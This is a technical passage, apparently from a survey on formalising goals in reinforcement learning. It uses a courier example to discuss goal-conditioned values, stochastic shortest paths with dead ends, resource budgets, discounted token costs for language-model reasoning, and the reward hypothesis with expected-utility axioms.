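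Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that many learning algorithms are tied to one formulation. For instance, contrastive reinforcement learning estimates the discounted share of time at the goal, so it suits persistent goals. The simplest version of hindsight experience replay treats the final state of a recorded run as if it had been the goal, which is close to the exact-timing formulation. An algorithm trained under one formulation may therefore do badly when tested under another.

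### When the formulations agree

If actions have deterministic effects, the quickest route is optimal both for a persistent goal and for an opportunity window of any length. An agent that takes it collects the largest discounted reward, has the most time left at the goal and meets every deadline that can be met. Some standard benchmarks are deterministic, so the choice between these two formulations does not change the best policy for them.

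Even when chance affects outcomes, persistent goals and opportunity windows share their optimal policies if the window never closes and the policy depends only on the current state and the goal. The value of a persistent goal is the discounted value of the first arrival multiplied by the discounted number of visits from then on. A policy that reaches the goal as well as possible from every state also returns to it as well as possible after leaving, so it maximises both factors. In the river example, removing the two-step limit makes the bridge optimal under an opportunity window too.

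If the agent can wait in any state, exact timing and an undiscounted opportunity window have the same best achievable probability of success, and at least one policy attains it under both. An agent that is at the goal at step K must have arrived by then, and one that arrives earlier can stay until step K. In the river example, setting γ to 1 makes the later jump the best choice for a two-step window, as it is for exact timing.

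Exact timing also becomes a persistent goal if the agent doesn't know K. Suppose an inspector ends the run with probability 1 − γ at each step, then checks whether the agent is at the goal when the run ends. The agent's chance of passing equals the discounted share of time it spends at the goal, so the two formulations rank all policies identically.

As γ approaches 1, the value of a persistent goal approaches the long-run share of time the agent spends in the goal state. For an opportunity window that never closes, the value is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)E[T], where T is the delay before arrival, provided that 1 − γ is small compared with 1/E[T]. Ranking policies by this value amounts to ranking them by expected arrival time. This works only for policies that are certain to arrive. The next section covers dead ends and steps that use different amounts of resources.

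### Value as distance

Suppose again that actions have certain effects, and that the agent earns a reward of 1 on first arrival, when the run ends. A policy that arrives after n steps is worth γⁿ. Since γ is less than 1, the best policy is the one with the smallest n, so the optimal value is

V*(s,g) = γ^d(s,g)

where d(s,g) is the fewest steps from state s to goal g. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, use this relation in both directions: the distance is the logarithm of the value to base γ. If γ is 0.9, for example, a value of 0.59 means that the goal is five steps away.

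These distances obey the triangle inequality. Going from s to g by way of a third state w is one possible route, so the shortest route can't be longer:

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

For values, the sum becomes a product: V*(s,g) ≥ V*(s,w) × V*(w,g). Distances need not be symmetric. With one-way streets, the trip from the depot to the customer may take ten steps and the trip back 12. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may be asymmetric. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) builds the inequality into the structure of a neural network, so the network can only produce estimates that satisfy it.

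When arrival is uncertain, value no longer corresponds to the number of steps. With γ at 0.99, the short track has a value of 0.931, equivalent to a distance of 7.1 steps, although the courier either arrives after two steps or never arrives. With γ at 0.999, the equivalent distance for the same track is 53 steps. Very different prospects can also have the same value. At γ = 0.99, certain arrival in ten steps and a 92% chance of arriving in two both have a value of about 0.90.

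The value still gives a lower bound on the chance of arriving soon. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent whose value is V = E[γᵀ] arrives within n steps with probability at least V − γⁿ⁺¹. This is because runs that arrive by step n contribute at most their own probability to V, and later runs contribute at most γⁿ⁺¹ in total. The bound can be weak. For the track, with γ = 0.99 and n = 100, it is 0.57, while the true probability is 0.95.

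The triangle inequality also still holds. An agent can follow the best policy for reaching w and then switch to the best policy for reaching g. The expected discount factors of the two stages multiply, and reaching g early on the way to w can only increase the value. The optimal policy for g does at least as well as this plan, so V*(s,g) is still at least V*(s,w) × V*(w,g). *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) uses −log E[γᵀ] as the distance, which turns this product back into a sum. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) proves a related result for distances built from the discounted time spent in each state.

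In a deterministic world, if a route passes through w, its value equals the value of the part up to w times the value of the rest. This *equality* can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a police officer sends the courier left or right with equal probability, and each way leads through a different square to the customer in two steps. The journey is worth γ². But the courier reaches the left-hand square only half the time, so multiplying the values of the two parts through that square gives ½γ × γ, half the correct answer. Jeon and Lee's learning method relies on the equality, so they limit the method to deterministic environments.

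### Goals with constraints

A customer who wants a parcel usually wants it unbroken. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, specify such tasks with two functions in place of a reward. One, f_g(s,a), gives the probability that an action in a state completes the goal. The other, f_c(s,a), gives the probability that it does *not* violate a constraint. The greatest achievable probability of success, κ, then satisfies

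κ(s) = max over a of [ f_g f_c + (1 − f_g) f_c Σ p(s′|s,a) κ(s′) ]

The agent succeeds if it completes the goal now without a violation, or if it neither completes the goal nor commits a violation now and succeeds later. If each of the ten steps on the long road has a 1% chance of breaking the parcel and the track is smooth, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 on the road and 0.95 on the track. This makes the track optimal without anyone having to set a penalty for a broken parcel.

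Ringstrom and Schrater break ties by the expected time to success. This chooses between equally safe roads and also rules out waiting forever. Without constraints, κ is the chance of ever arriving, and waiting one step at the depot leaves it at 1. Waiting therefore attains the maximum in the equation, even though a courier who always waits never delivers anything. Under discounting, any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is optimal, but here the tie-break is also needed. Putting the probability of success first and speed second gives the same priorities as Blackwell optimality with a reward of 1 on arrival.

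Ringstrom and Schrater argue that agents should do without rewards because you can't tell from a reward-based value which events it stands for, whereas κ is the probability of a stated event. This is an advantage for anyone who has to check a plan. But κ is also the expected return when the agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing without a violation and any violation ends the run with no reward, so it isn't a different kind of standard.

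The criterion also treats all failures alike. A route that delivers the parcel with probability 0.01 and otherwise smashes it scores 0.01. Leaving the parcel safely at the depot scores 0, so the optimal courier takes the route. Ringstrom and Schrater's method records the probabilities and times of violations separately, which lets a supervisor reject the plan, but the maximisation itself does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Requirements about the order of events, such as collecting a signature before handing over the parcel, need memory or a formal language for histories, which a later section covers.

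### Policies that take the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a|s,g), takes both the current state and the goal as inputs. A courier following one can choose different actions at the depot for different customers. The policy is optimal if, for every goal, it does at least as well as any other policy from every state. Its choices for one goal don't constrain its choices for another, so combining an optimal policy for each goal gives an optimal goal-conditioned policy. A policy that doesn't take the goal as input has to trade off performance on different goals.

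Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, train such policies with a reward of −1 per step until the agent is within a set distance of the goal. If the run has no time limit and ends on arrival, this scheme ranks all policies in the same order as a single reward of 1 on arrival, because its discounted return, −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), rises linearly with γᵀ. With γ at 0.99, the track again comes first, scoring −6.9 against the road's −9.6.

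A goal-conditioned policy can learn to reach a goal from recorded runs that weren't collected for that goal. A run that missed its target still shows how to reach the states it passed through. Combining parts of different runs may also help, but pairing states and goals at random produces many pairs with no route between them. Yang and Pajarinen train a classifier to identify goals that are likely to be reachable and use those more often. On one simulated task, HandBlock-Z, this improved performance by nearly 50% over the baseline.

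Jeon and Lee use the multiplication rule for values along a route. Their method repeatedly halves a recorded run until it reaches single steps, whose value is γ. It learns the values of short segments first, then multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. It also uses a second training objective to look for shortcuts that combine segments from different runs. In a large simulated maze, learning long segments before short ones cut the success rate from 93% to 18%.

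They also tested the method on CALVIN, a simulated object-manipulation environment, where success meant completing four subtasks in sequence. The training data were 1,239 recorded runs covering 34 subtasks. The method completed all four subtasks in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best competing method that plans through intermediate goals and 0% for every competing method that doesn't. On the five hardest long-horizon tasks in another benchmark, OGBench, its average success score was 64, against 55 for the best earlier method. But methods with intermediate goals still scored higher on both block-moving tasks in that group, 74 to 37 and 15 to 5.

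Training here optimized the discounted time of first arrival, while the CALVIN test counted completed sequences. This difference doesn't matter for a perfect learner in a deterministic world, because the quickest route also gives the best chance of finishing in time. But an imperfect learner can improve more on one measure than on the other.

Other gains come from larger networks. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to maximise the likelihood of reaching commanded goals. Most earlier work used two to five layers. Their agents received no rewards or demonstrations, and performance on simulated movement and manipulation tasks rose by a factor of 2 to 50. The size of such a factor depends on how one measures performance. In a run of 20 steps, an agent that always arrives at step 1 has the same success rate as one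 that always arrives at step 19, but it spends ten times as long at the goal.

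## How is reaching a goal with minimal resources made precise?

So far every step has counted the same, but steps can use different amounts of fuel, money or battery charge. The stochastic shortest path problem is the standard way to formulate reaching a goal with as little of a resource as possible. Every action in every state has a cost, the run ends at the goal, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. Costs are not discounted, so later ones count in full.

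### When a cheapest policy exists

Write c(s,a) for the expected cost of action a in state s, and J(s) for the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from s. J is 0 at the goal. Everywhere else it satisfies

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) J(s′) ]

This is Bellman's equation with costs in place of rewards and a discount factor of 1. Suppose that each step has a cost of 1 until the courier arrives, whether he drives or waits, and that a failed crossing washes his van back to the depot instead of trapping it. The long road has a cost of 10. The short track takes two steps and returns him to the depot with probability 0.05, so the expected cost of always taking it satisfies J = 2 + 0.05J, which gives J ≈ 2.1. The track's expected cost is much lower than the road's because a failed crossing only delays him.

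Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, so without it another condition is needed. A policy is *proper* if it is certain to reach the goal eventually from every state. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cai, Ma and Du, 2022) expresses this as the number of steps to the goal being finite with probability 1. The number of steps needn't have an upper limit. The courier on the track may fail any number of times, but the chance of failing k times in a row is 0.05ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

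Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave two conditions for the problem to have a sensible solution. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, takes them as the starting point:

- At least one policy is proper.
- Every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from some starting state.

Under these conditions, the cost equation has exactly one solution, and at least one optimal policy is proper and always takes the same action in the same state. The second condition holds in the setting of Cai and colleagues because every action has a cost of at least some fixed positive amount. An improper policy has some chance of running forever, and such a run has an infinite total cost.

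### Why arrival has to be required or rewarded

A courier who pays only for fuel does best to stay at the depot, as the first section showed. This violates the second condition because staying put is improper but free. If he can only stay put or take the road, which costs 10, the cost equation at the depot is J = min(J, 10), and every number up to 10 satisfies it. If waiting costs 1 per step, the equation becomes J = min(1 + J, 10), and its only solution is 10.

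A penalty for waiting is therefore one way to get the parcel delivered. Another is a reward for arrival, which makes the road worth taking if the reward exceeds 10 units of fuel. The third is to require arrival and compare only the policies that are certain to achieve it.

The third way can leave no optimal policy if costs are discounted, as with the earlier courier who earned a reward for every step at the depot but had to deliver eventually. In *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021) give an example in which an agent can wait at no cost or move to its target at a cost of 1. If it waits n steps before moving, the discounted cost is γⁿ, so waiting one more step always lowers the cost. Adding a cost of 0.1 per step of waiting doesn't solve the problem when γ is below 0.9, because waiting forever then costs 0.1/(1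 − γ), which is less than 1, and the agent still gains by putting off the move.

Savas and colleagues prove that policies that ignore the time can always get as close as one likes to the lowest possible cost. In their example, the agent can leave with a small fixed probability at each step. Such a policy meets the formal requirement, but an employer would probably not want it. Discounting the costs of reaching the goal encourages the agent to delay, unlike discounting a reward for arrival, which encourages it to hurry. Without discounting, the move costs 1 whenever it happens, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

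### What dead ends do to expected cost

Suppose the river again traps the van for good, and every step before arrival costs 1. The river is then a dead end, a state from which the van can no longer reach the goal. A stranded courier adds 1 to the total cost at every step forever, so the track has an infinite expected cost even though it leads to the goal 19 times in 20. Taking the road still costs 10 and is the best policy from the depot.

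Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, treat this as the mild case, because the courier can avoid the dead end if he starts at the depot. The definition changes only slightly, to require that the policy be certain to reach the goal from the given start instead of from every state. Some algorithms fail, including value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated cost of every state and never finishes because the estimate for the river keeps growing. Search methods that concentrate on promising states can still find the road.

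The definition fails to rank policies if every policy risks a dead end. If the road is closed, every policy from the depot has an infinite expected cost. Taking the track then ties with never leaving the depot, and a route with a one-in-a-million risk of a dead end would tie with both. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where no plan removes the risk of death but some plans are clearly better than others.

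### Putting a price on failure

The simplest repair is to give failure a finite price. Suppose that a stranded run costs D in all. With the road open, the short track then costs

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × D = 1.9 + 0.05D

on average, compared with 10 for the road. The track wins if D is below 162. An employer who puts the loss of the van and parcel at 100 should send the courier along the track, and one who puts it at 500 should send him by road.

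Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who has bought an expensive concert ticket and needs to fly to another city that day. A private jet would almost certainly get her there in time. A connecting airline flight is much cheaper but riskier. If she misses the concert, she loses only the price of the ticket, so the airline flight is the sensible choice.

If the penalty D applies only when the agent enters a dead end, a state with a small chance of reaching the goal can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose that D is 100 and that the only action in some state has a cost of 2, reaches the goal once in 100 tries, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101, compared with 100 for a dead end. Raising D doesn't help in general, since an action with a higher cost would produce the same result.

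To avoid this, Kolobov and colleagues let the agent give up in any state for a penalty of D, which caps the cost of every state at D. The problem then becomes an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem with one extra action that leads straight to the goal at a cost of D, so the standard algorithms work. The courier incurs this penalty on top of the steps he has already taken, so the track costs 2 + 0.05D. The size of D determines whether he pursues the goal at all, as well as which route he takes. He gives up at once if D is below about 2.1, takes the track if D is between 2.1 and 160, and takes the road if D is higher.

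The penalty D affects the chance of success only indirectly. In another of the paper's examples, one action costs 3 and always works, while a second costs 1 and works half the time. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the criterion ranks them equally even though the second fails half the time.

### Putting the chance of success first

If no finite penalty for failure is large enough, one can compare policies by their probability of reaching the goal and use resource use only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues call this problem iSSPUDE, a stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty. Among the policies most likely to succeed, it selects the one whose successful runs use the fewest resources on average. This rule chooses the courier's road over the track because the probability of arrival is 1 by road and 0.95 by track. It would still choose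 the road if the road took a million steps and the track failed once in a billion trips.

The calculation has two stages. The first finds the highest probability of success P*(s) from each state s and discards every action that doesn't attain it. The second minimises cost with the remaining actions, but replaces each transition probability p(s′|s,a) by

p(s′|s,a) × P*(s′) / P*(s)

This is the probability of moving to s′ *given that the run will succeed*. For example, if the road is closed, P* is 0.95 at the ford and 1 at the customer's door, so the adjusted probability of crossing is 0.95 × 1/0.95 = 1. Successful runs on the track therefore cost 2. Successful runs never enter dead ends, so the adjusted process has none.

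Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold penalty above which the finite-penalty and probability-first criteria share all their optimal policies. For the courier, this threshold is 160. In their tests on 21 benchmark planning problems, a penalty of 500 always gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria, and the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster to solve. But they know of no principled way to choose the penalty in advance, so there is no guarantee that a chosen penalty will be large enough.

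Two later criteria keep the same first priority. In 2012, Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the stochastic safest and shortest path problem (S³P). According to Otsubo, it relaxes iSSPUDE's assumptions about costs at dead ends but still ignores failed runs when it compares costs. In 2017, Trevizan and Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed the "min-cost given max-prob" criterion (MCMP), which also counts the cost of a failed run until success becomes impossible.

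This difference can change which policy is best. Suppose the courier must choose between two mountain passes, each of which traps him with probability ½. The northern pass takes nine steps, with the danger at the last step. The southern pass takes ten, with the danger at the first step. S³P counts only successful runs, so the northern pass is optimal under it. MCMP also counts failed runs, which take nine steps in the north but only one in the south. The expected number of steps is then 9 in the north and ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 in the south, so the southern pass is optimal under MCMP. Counting failed runs makes sense if the courier's fuel is valuable even when the parcel is lost.

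### Trading success against cost

Otsubo objects that putting the probability of reaching the goal first can be too conservative, and instead minimises cost among all policies that fail with probability at most ε. If ε is at least 0.05, the courier can take the track. If ε is 0.02, his best policy is to take the track with probability 0.4 and the road otherwise. He then fails with probability 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and his average cost is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8, counting the two steps of a failed crossing.

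To make the calculation easier, Otsubo replaces the probability of failure with 1 − E[γᵀ], where T is the arrival time. This number is never lower than the true probability, so any policy that keeps it at or below the limit ε also keeps the true probability at or below ε. But it can also rule out policies that meet the limit. With γ at 0.99, the number for the road is 0.096 although the road never fails, so an ε of 0.05 would rule it out. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

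The GUBS criterion, which Freire and Delgado proposed in 2017, needs no fixed limit on failure. (The letters stand for "goals with utility-based semantics".) It scores a run by a utility u(C) that falls as the total cost C rises, and adds a bonus K if the run reaches the goal. The best policy has the highest expected score. If u(C) is 0.9ᶜ, a run that never ends scores 0, and the courier's options score

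road: 0.9¹⁰ + K ≈ 0.35 + K

track: 0.95 × (0.9² + K) ≈ 0.77 + 0.95K

The road is the better choice if K exceeds about 8.4. When K is zero, the criterion reduces to the discounted time of first arrival from the previous section.

GUBS limits how much success the agent will give up to save resources. If K is 15.4 or more, the agent takes the road however long it is, because K alone exceeds the track's total score. With a finite penalty D, the agent always rejects a long enough road. If D is 1,000, the track counts as 51.9 steps, so the agent prefers it to any road of 52 steps or more. GUBS also differs from putting probability first, under which even a tiny gain in the chance of success justifies using any amount of resources.

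| Criterion | What it compares | Courier's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty | Expected cost, with a stranded run costing D in all | Track if D is below 162 |
| iSSPUDE and S³P | Chance of success, then the cost of successful runs | Road |
| MCMP | Chance of success, then the cost of all runs up to the point of no return | Road |
| Limit on failure | Cost, among policies that fail with probability at most ε | Track if ε is at least 0.05, otherwise a mixture |
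| GUBS with u(C) = 0.9ᶜ | Expected utility of cost plus a bonus K for success | Track if K is below 8.4 |

None of these criteria is correct for every case. A penalty for failure that can be traded off against resource use is suitable when the loss can be replaced or insured. If no saving could justify the loss, it makes sense to maximize the probability of success first and minimize resource use second, but this rule gives a one-in-a-billion difference in probability the same priority over savings as a difference of one half.

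### Budgets

An employer who has a limited amount of fuel but doesn't want to put a price on it can use a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of each cost below a limit. Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, describe the usual way to solve it. The unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, with later times discounted. The total reward and every total cost are weighted sums of these numbers, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

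The best policy may now have to be randomized. Suppose the courier wants the best chance of delivering but may use at most six units of fuel per trip on average. The road uses ten units and the track two. If he has to choose the same route every time, he must take the track, and he succeeds with probability 0.95. If he tosses a coin before each trip to choose the route, he uses six units on average and succeeds with probability 0.975. Dolgov and Durfee also note that there may no longer be one policy that is best from every starting state.

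A hard budget must hold on every trip, whereas a limit on the average lets some trips exceed it. The coin-tossing courier uses ten units on half his trips, so if his tank holds only six, he can't take the road at all. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) expresses a hard budget by making the amount already spent part of the state. Any run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure, and the agent maximises its chance of arriving, just as it would without a budget. The number of states grows with the budget, so the calculation can become slow.

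Randour and colleagues compare several kinds of limit using the example of an employee's trip to work. Cycling takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but 71 in heavy traffic, which happens on one day in ten. The train gets him there in 37 minutes on nine days in ten. On the other days, he can wait for it in steps of three minutes or go home and choose another way.

| Requirement | Best plan | Result |
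|---|---|---|
| Lowest average time | Drive | 33 minutes on average |
| Arrive within 40 minutes with probability at least 0.95 | Wait for the train as long as necessary | Succeeds with probability 0.99 |
| Lowest guaranteed time | Cycle | 45 minutes every time |
| Never take more than 60 minutes, then lowest average time | Try the train, but go home and cycle after three delays | At most 58 minutes, 37.3 on average |

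The last plan guarantees arrival within an hour and adds only about four minutes to the lowest average time. It requires memory because the employee has to count the delays. The plan with the lowest average time and the plan with the lowest guaranteed time require no memory. Randour and colleagues point out that both are easy to compute, while a plan that combines a guarantee with a good average is much harder to compute.

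The same article considers days when the train service may be on strike or an accident may block the highway, and the employee doesn't know about either in advance. Randour and colleagues look for a single policy that works in each situation, rather than giving these events probabilities and optimising the average. Under the policy they construct, the employee arrives with probability at least 0.95 within 40 minutes if there is no strike, within 50 if there is only a strike, and within 75 if there are both a strike and an accident. The employee waits for the train at most twice before switching to the car, and leaves the highway only after failing twice to make progress.

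### More than one resource

Time and money can be combined into one cost if someone decides how many dollars a minute is worth. Otherwise, one can set a separate limit for each. In another example from Randour and colleagues, a commuter wants to arrive within 40 minutes on at least 80% of days and spend at most $10 on at least half of them. A taxi is fast enough but too expensive. The bus costs $3 and takes 30 minutes, but it departs on only 70% of attempts, so a commuter who relies on it alone would miss the time limit too often.

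The commuter can meet both requirements by trying the bus once and taking a taxi if the bus doesn't leave. She then arrives within 40 minutes with probability 0.997 and pays only $3 on 70% of days. She can also meet them without memory by choosing at random before each attempt, taking the bus with probability 3/5 and a taxi otherwise. Meeting several such limits at once can require both memory and randomness. The limits determine which policies are acceptable but don't rank them, so very different policies may qualify.

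Whether a resource is used up also matters. Fuel is consumable, since each trip uses more of it. A van is reusable, so the courier needs one if his policy ever involves driving, but he doesn't need a second van for a second trip. The cost of a reusable resource therefore depends on which actions the policy might take. Because this cost isn't a sum over steps, the linear program for average costs doesn't apply.

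Dolgov and Durfee study how to share such resources among several agents. The value of a set of vehicles to a delivery company is the value of the best policy the company can follow with them, so finding the value of each set requires solving a planning problem. With 100 resources there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. Dolgov and Durfee's method avoids valuing every set separately by planning and allocating at the same time, and it solved problems of this size in minutes.

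A plan that uses minimal resources can leave little room for error. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose direct path passes close to trees, where a single gust could make it crash. The paper measures a policy's resilience by the number of disturbances it takes to push its chance of success below an acceptable level. When this number is an expected value, finding it is itself a stochastic shortest path problem, in which an adversary tries to break the policy and each disturbance adds 1 to the total being minimized. An agent can then choose the most resilient policy among those that succeed often enough, even if it takes a longer route.

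### Accuracy first, length second

Discounting offers another way to put success first and cost second. Ayoub and colleagues prove this for tasks with a fixed maximum length in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the run ends in success and 0 otherwise. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average length of its successful runs, and H the maximum length. The discounted value of the policy is then

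p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)] + R

where the remainder R is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)² in size. As γ approaches 1, the value approaches p, so a policy with a lower chance of success eventually loses. If two policies have the same p, the term in 1 − γ decides, and the one with the smaller L wins. Blackwell optimal policies, which stay optimal for every γ close enough to 1, therefore maximise the chance of success and then minimise the length of successful runs.

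The courier's road has p = 1 and L = 10, and the track has p = 0.95 and L = 2. Their approximate values are equal when 1 − γ is about 0.0062, close to the exact threshold of 0.0064 from the earlier section on reward.

The theorem also holds if the agent can choose only from a restricted set of policies. This matters for language models, since no network can represent every possible way of answering a question. A finite set of policies always contains a Blackwell optimal one.

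Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per step as equivalent to discounting. Both put success first when the penalty or discounting is slight enough, but they can break ties differently if some runs fail. Discounting ignores the length of a failed run, because a discounted reward of 0 is still 0, while a step penalty counts the steps of failed runs too. In the example of the two mountain passes, if a run ends when the courier is trapped, discounting favours the northern pass and a step penalty favours the southern one. S³P and MCMP disagree in the same way.

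### Penalising the tokens of a language model

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each token, a word or part of a word, takes time and computing power. Ayoub and colleagues treat a token as a step and a correct answer as the goal. In training, a correct answer earns γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, and a wrong one earns nothing. (How an agent should weigh the cost of its own thinking more generally is the subject of a later section.)

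They discount only the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on one test fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalise the model for changing too much at once from a recent copy of itself, since it could otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

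Like the bounds for general processes, their bound on how close γ must be to 1 is too cautious to use here, because every possible sequence of tokens is a state. They tried several discount factors instead. For each model and dataset, they chose the one that gave the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The paper does not list the chosen values.

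The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MATH, a set of harder ones. Accuracy is the percentage of problems the model solves at the first attempt, and length is the average number of tokens in a response. The figures are averages over three training runs, with ten evaluations each.

| Test and model | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Length without discounting | Length with discounting |
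|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |

Responses became about 22% shorter in three of the four cases and 13% shorter in the other, while accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Discounted training produces fewer tokens per answer, so Ayoub and colleagues had the model generate more answers when needed to keep the total amount of training data comparable.

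They also trained two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, on a different set of maths problems and tested them on four other benchmarks. Phi-4's responses became 33% to 43% shorter. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 61% on problems from the 2023 AMC contest and from 14% to 19% on AIME 2025. Both tests are small (AIME 2025 has 30 problems), so these gains are weak evidence that shorter reasoning is more accurate. On the OLYMPIAD benchmark, accuracy fell slightly for both models, from 36.9% to 35.7% for Phi-4 and from 35.1% to 34.8% for Qwen2.5 14B.

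In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K, discounting more heavily, by lowering γ, steadily shortened the responses but eventually reduced accuracy. This fits the theorem, which guarantees maximum success only when γ is close enough to 1. However, the theorem concerns exactly optimal policies, and training may not find one. The experiments show that these models were using more tokens than they needed. The responses were short, at most about 1,300 tokens on average, so the results are weaker evidence about models that reason at much greater length.

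Other methods published in 2025, including those of Arora and Zanette, Su and Cardie, and Xiang and colleagues, penalise length directly. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that several of these methods should also put accuracy first if the penalty is small enough. The threshold depends on the problem, so it is hard to choose one penalty for both easy and difficult questions.

Suppose a model can solve a difficult problem with certainty in 10,000 tokens, or guess the answer after 100 tokens and be right 40% of the time. With a γ of 0.9999 per token, the full solution is worth 0.37 and the guess 0.40, so the optimal policy guesses. With a γ of 0.99999, they are worth 0.90 and 0.40, so the optimal policy works out the solution. For any finite set of problems, there is a γ close enough to 1 for all of them, but the most demanding problem determines how close it must be. On an easy problem that the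 model can solve in either 100 or 200 tokens, the same γ of 0.99999 makes the shorter solution worth only 0.1% more, which gives the model little incentive to be brief.

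## Which goals can be expressed as reward to be maximised?

Earlier sections expressed some goals as rewards, such as a reward of 1 on arrival, and others in different ways, such as a limit on average fuel use. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook cited earlier, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, according to which pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. Bowling and colleagues set out to settle whether this is true.

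The reward hypothesis concerns the goals someone can state, and people easily confuse it with a later claim about the abilities an agent develops. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that "reward is enough" for intelligence, meaning that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Either claim could be true without the other. An animal might become intelligent by maximising food even if no reward expresses fairness, and every goal might have a matching reward even if no agent ever became intelligent by maximising one. Bowling and colleagues point out that if one also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, the reward hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

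### Four axioms for a single number

Bowling and colleagues make the hypothesis precise by treating a goal as a preference relation over lotteries over finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every length from some point onwards, its lottery over histories of that length is at least as good. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies as the goal does. The discount factor may differ from step to step, so the definition covers discounted sums, plain totals, long-run averages and runs that end.

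The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s. For each one, the courier and his customers provide an example of a goal that breaks it.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other | A customer cannot rank a slow, certain delivery against a fast, risky one, and is not indifferent between them |
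| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A customer prefers road to track, track to no attempt, and no attempt to road |
| Independence | Mixing A and B in the same proportion with the same third lottery does not change their ranking | An employer wants the best chance of delivery with at most six units of fuel on average |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | An employer puts the chance of delivery first and uses fuel only to break ties |

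Independence is the least obvious of the four axioms. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the apple is better.

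The fuel limit breaks this rule. The road uses ten units, so the employer rejects it in favour of the track, which uses two and delivers with probability 0.95. If each option is mixed half and half with the track, the track stays the same, but the road becomes the coin toss from the previous section, which uses six units on average and delivers with probability 0.975. The employer prefers the coin toss to the track, so her ranking has reversed. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained problems fall outside the reward hypothesis.

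Continuity fails when the employer gives success strict priority over saving fuel. Let A be certain delivery using two units of fuel, B certain delivery using ten, and C no delivery. The employer prefers A to B, but prefers B to any mixture of A and C that has some chance of failure. Continuity requires a probability at which the employer is indifferent between B and a mixture of A and C, and here there is none.

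Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation satisfies the four axioms exactly when some utility function ranks lotteries by the average utility of their outcomes. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. When there are finitely many outcomes, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct the utilities by giving the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. Suppose a prompt parcel is the best outcome and no parcel is the worst. If a customer finds a late parcel exactly as good as a 70% chance of a prompt one and a 30% chance of none, the late parcel gets 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists, and independence lets us replace the late parcel with the equivalent gamble inside any larger lottery.

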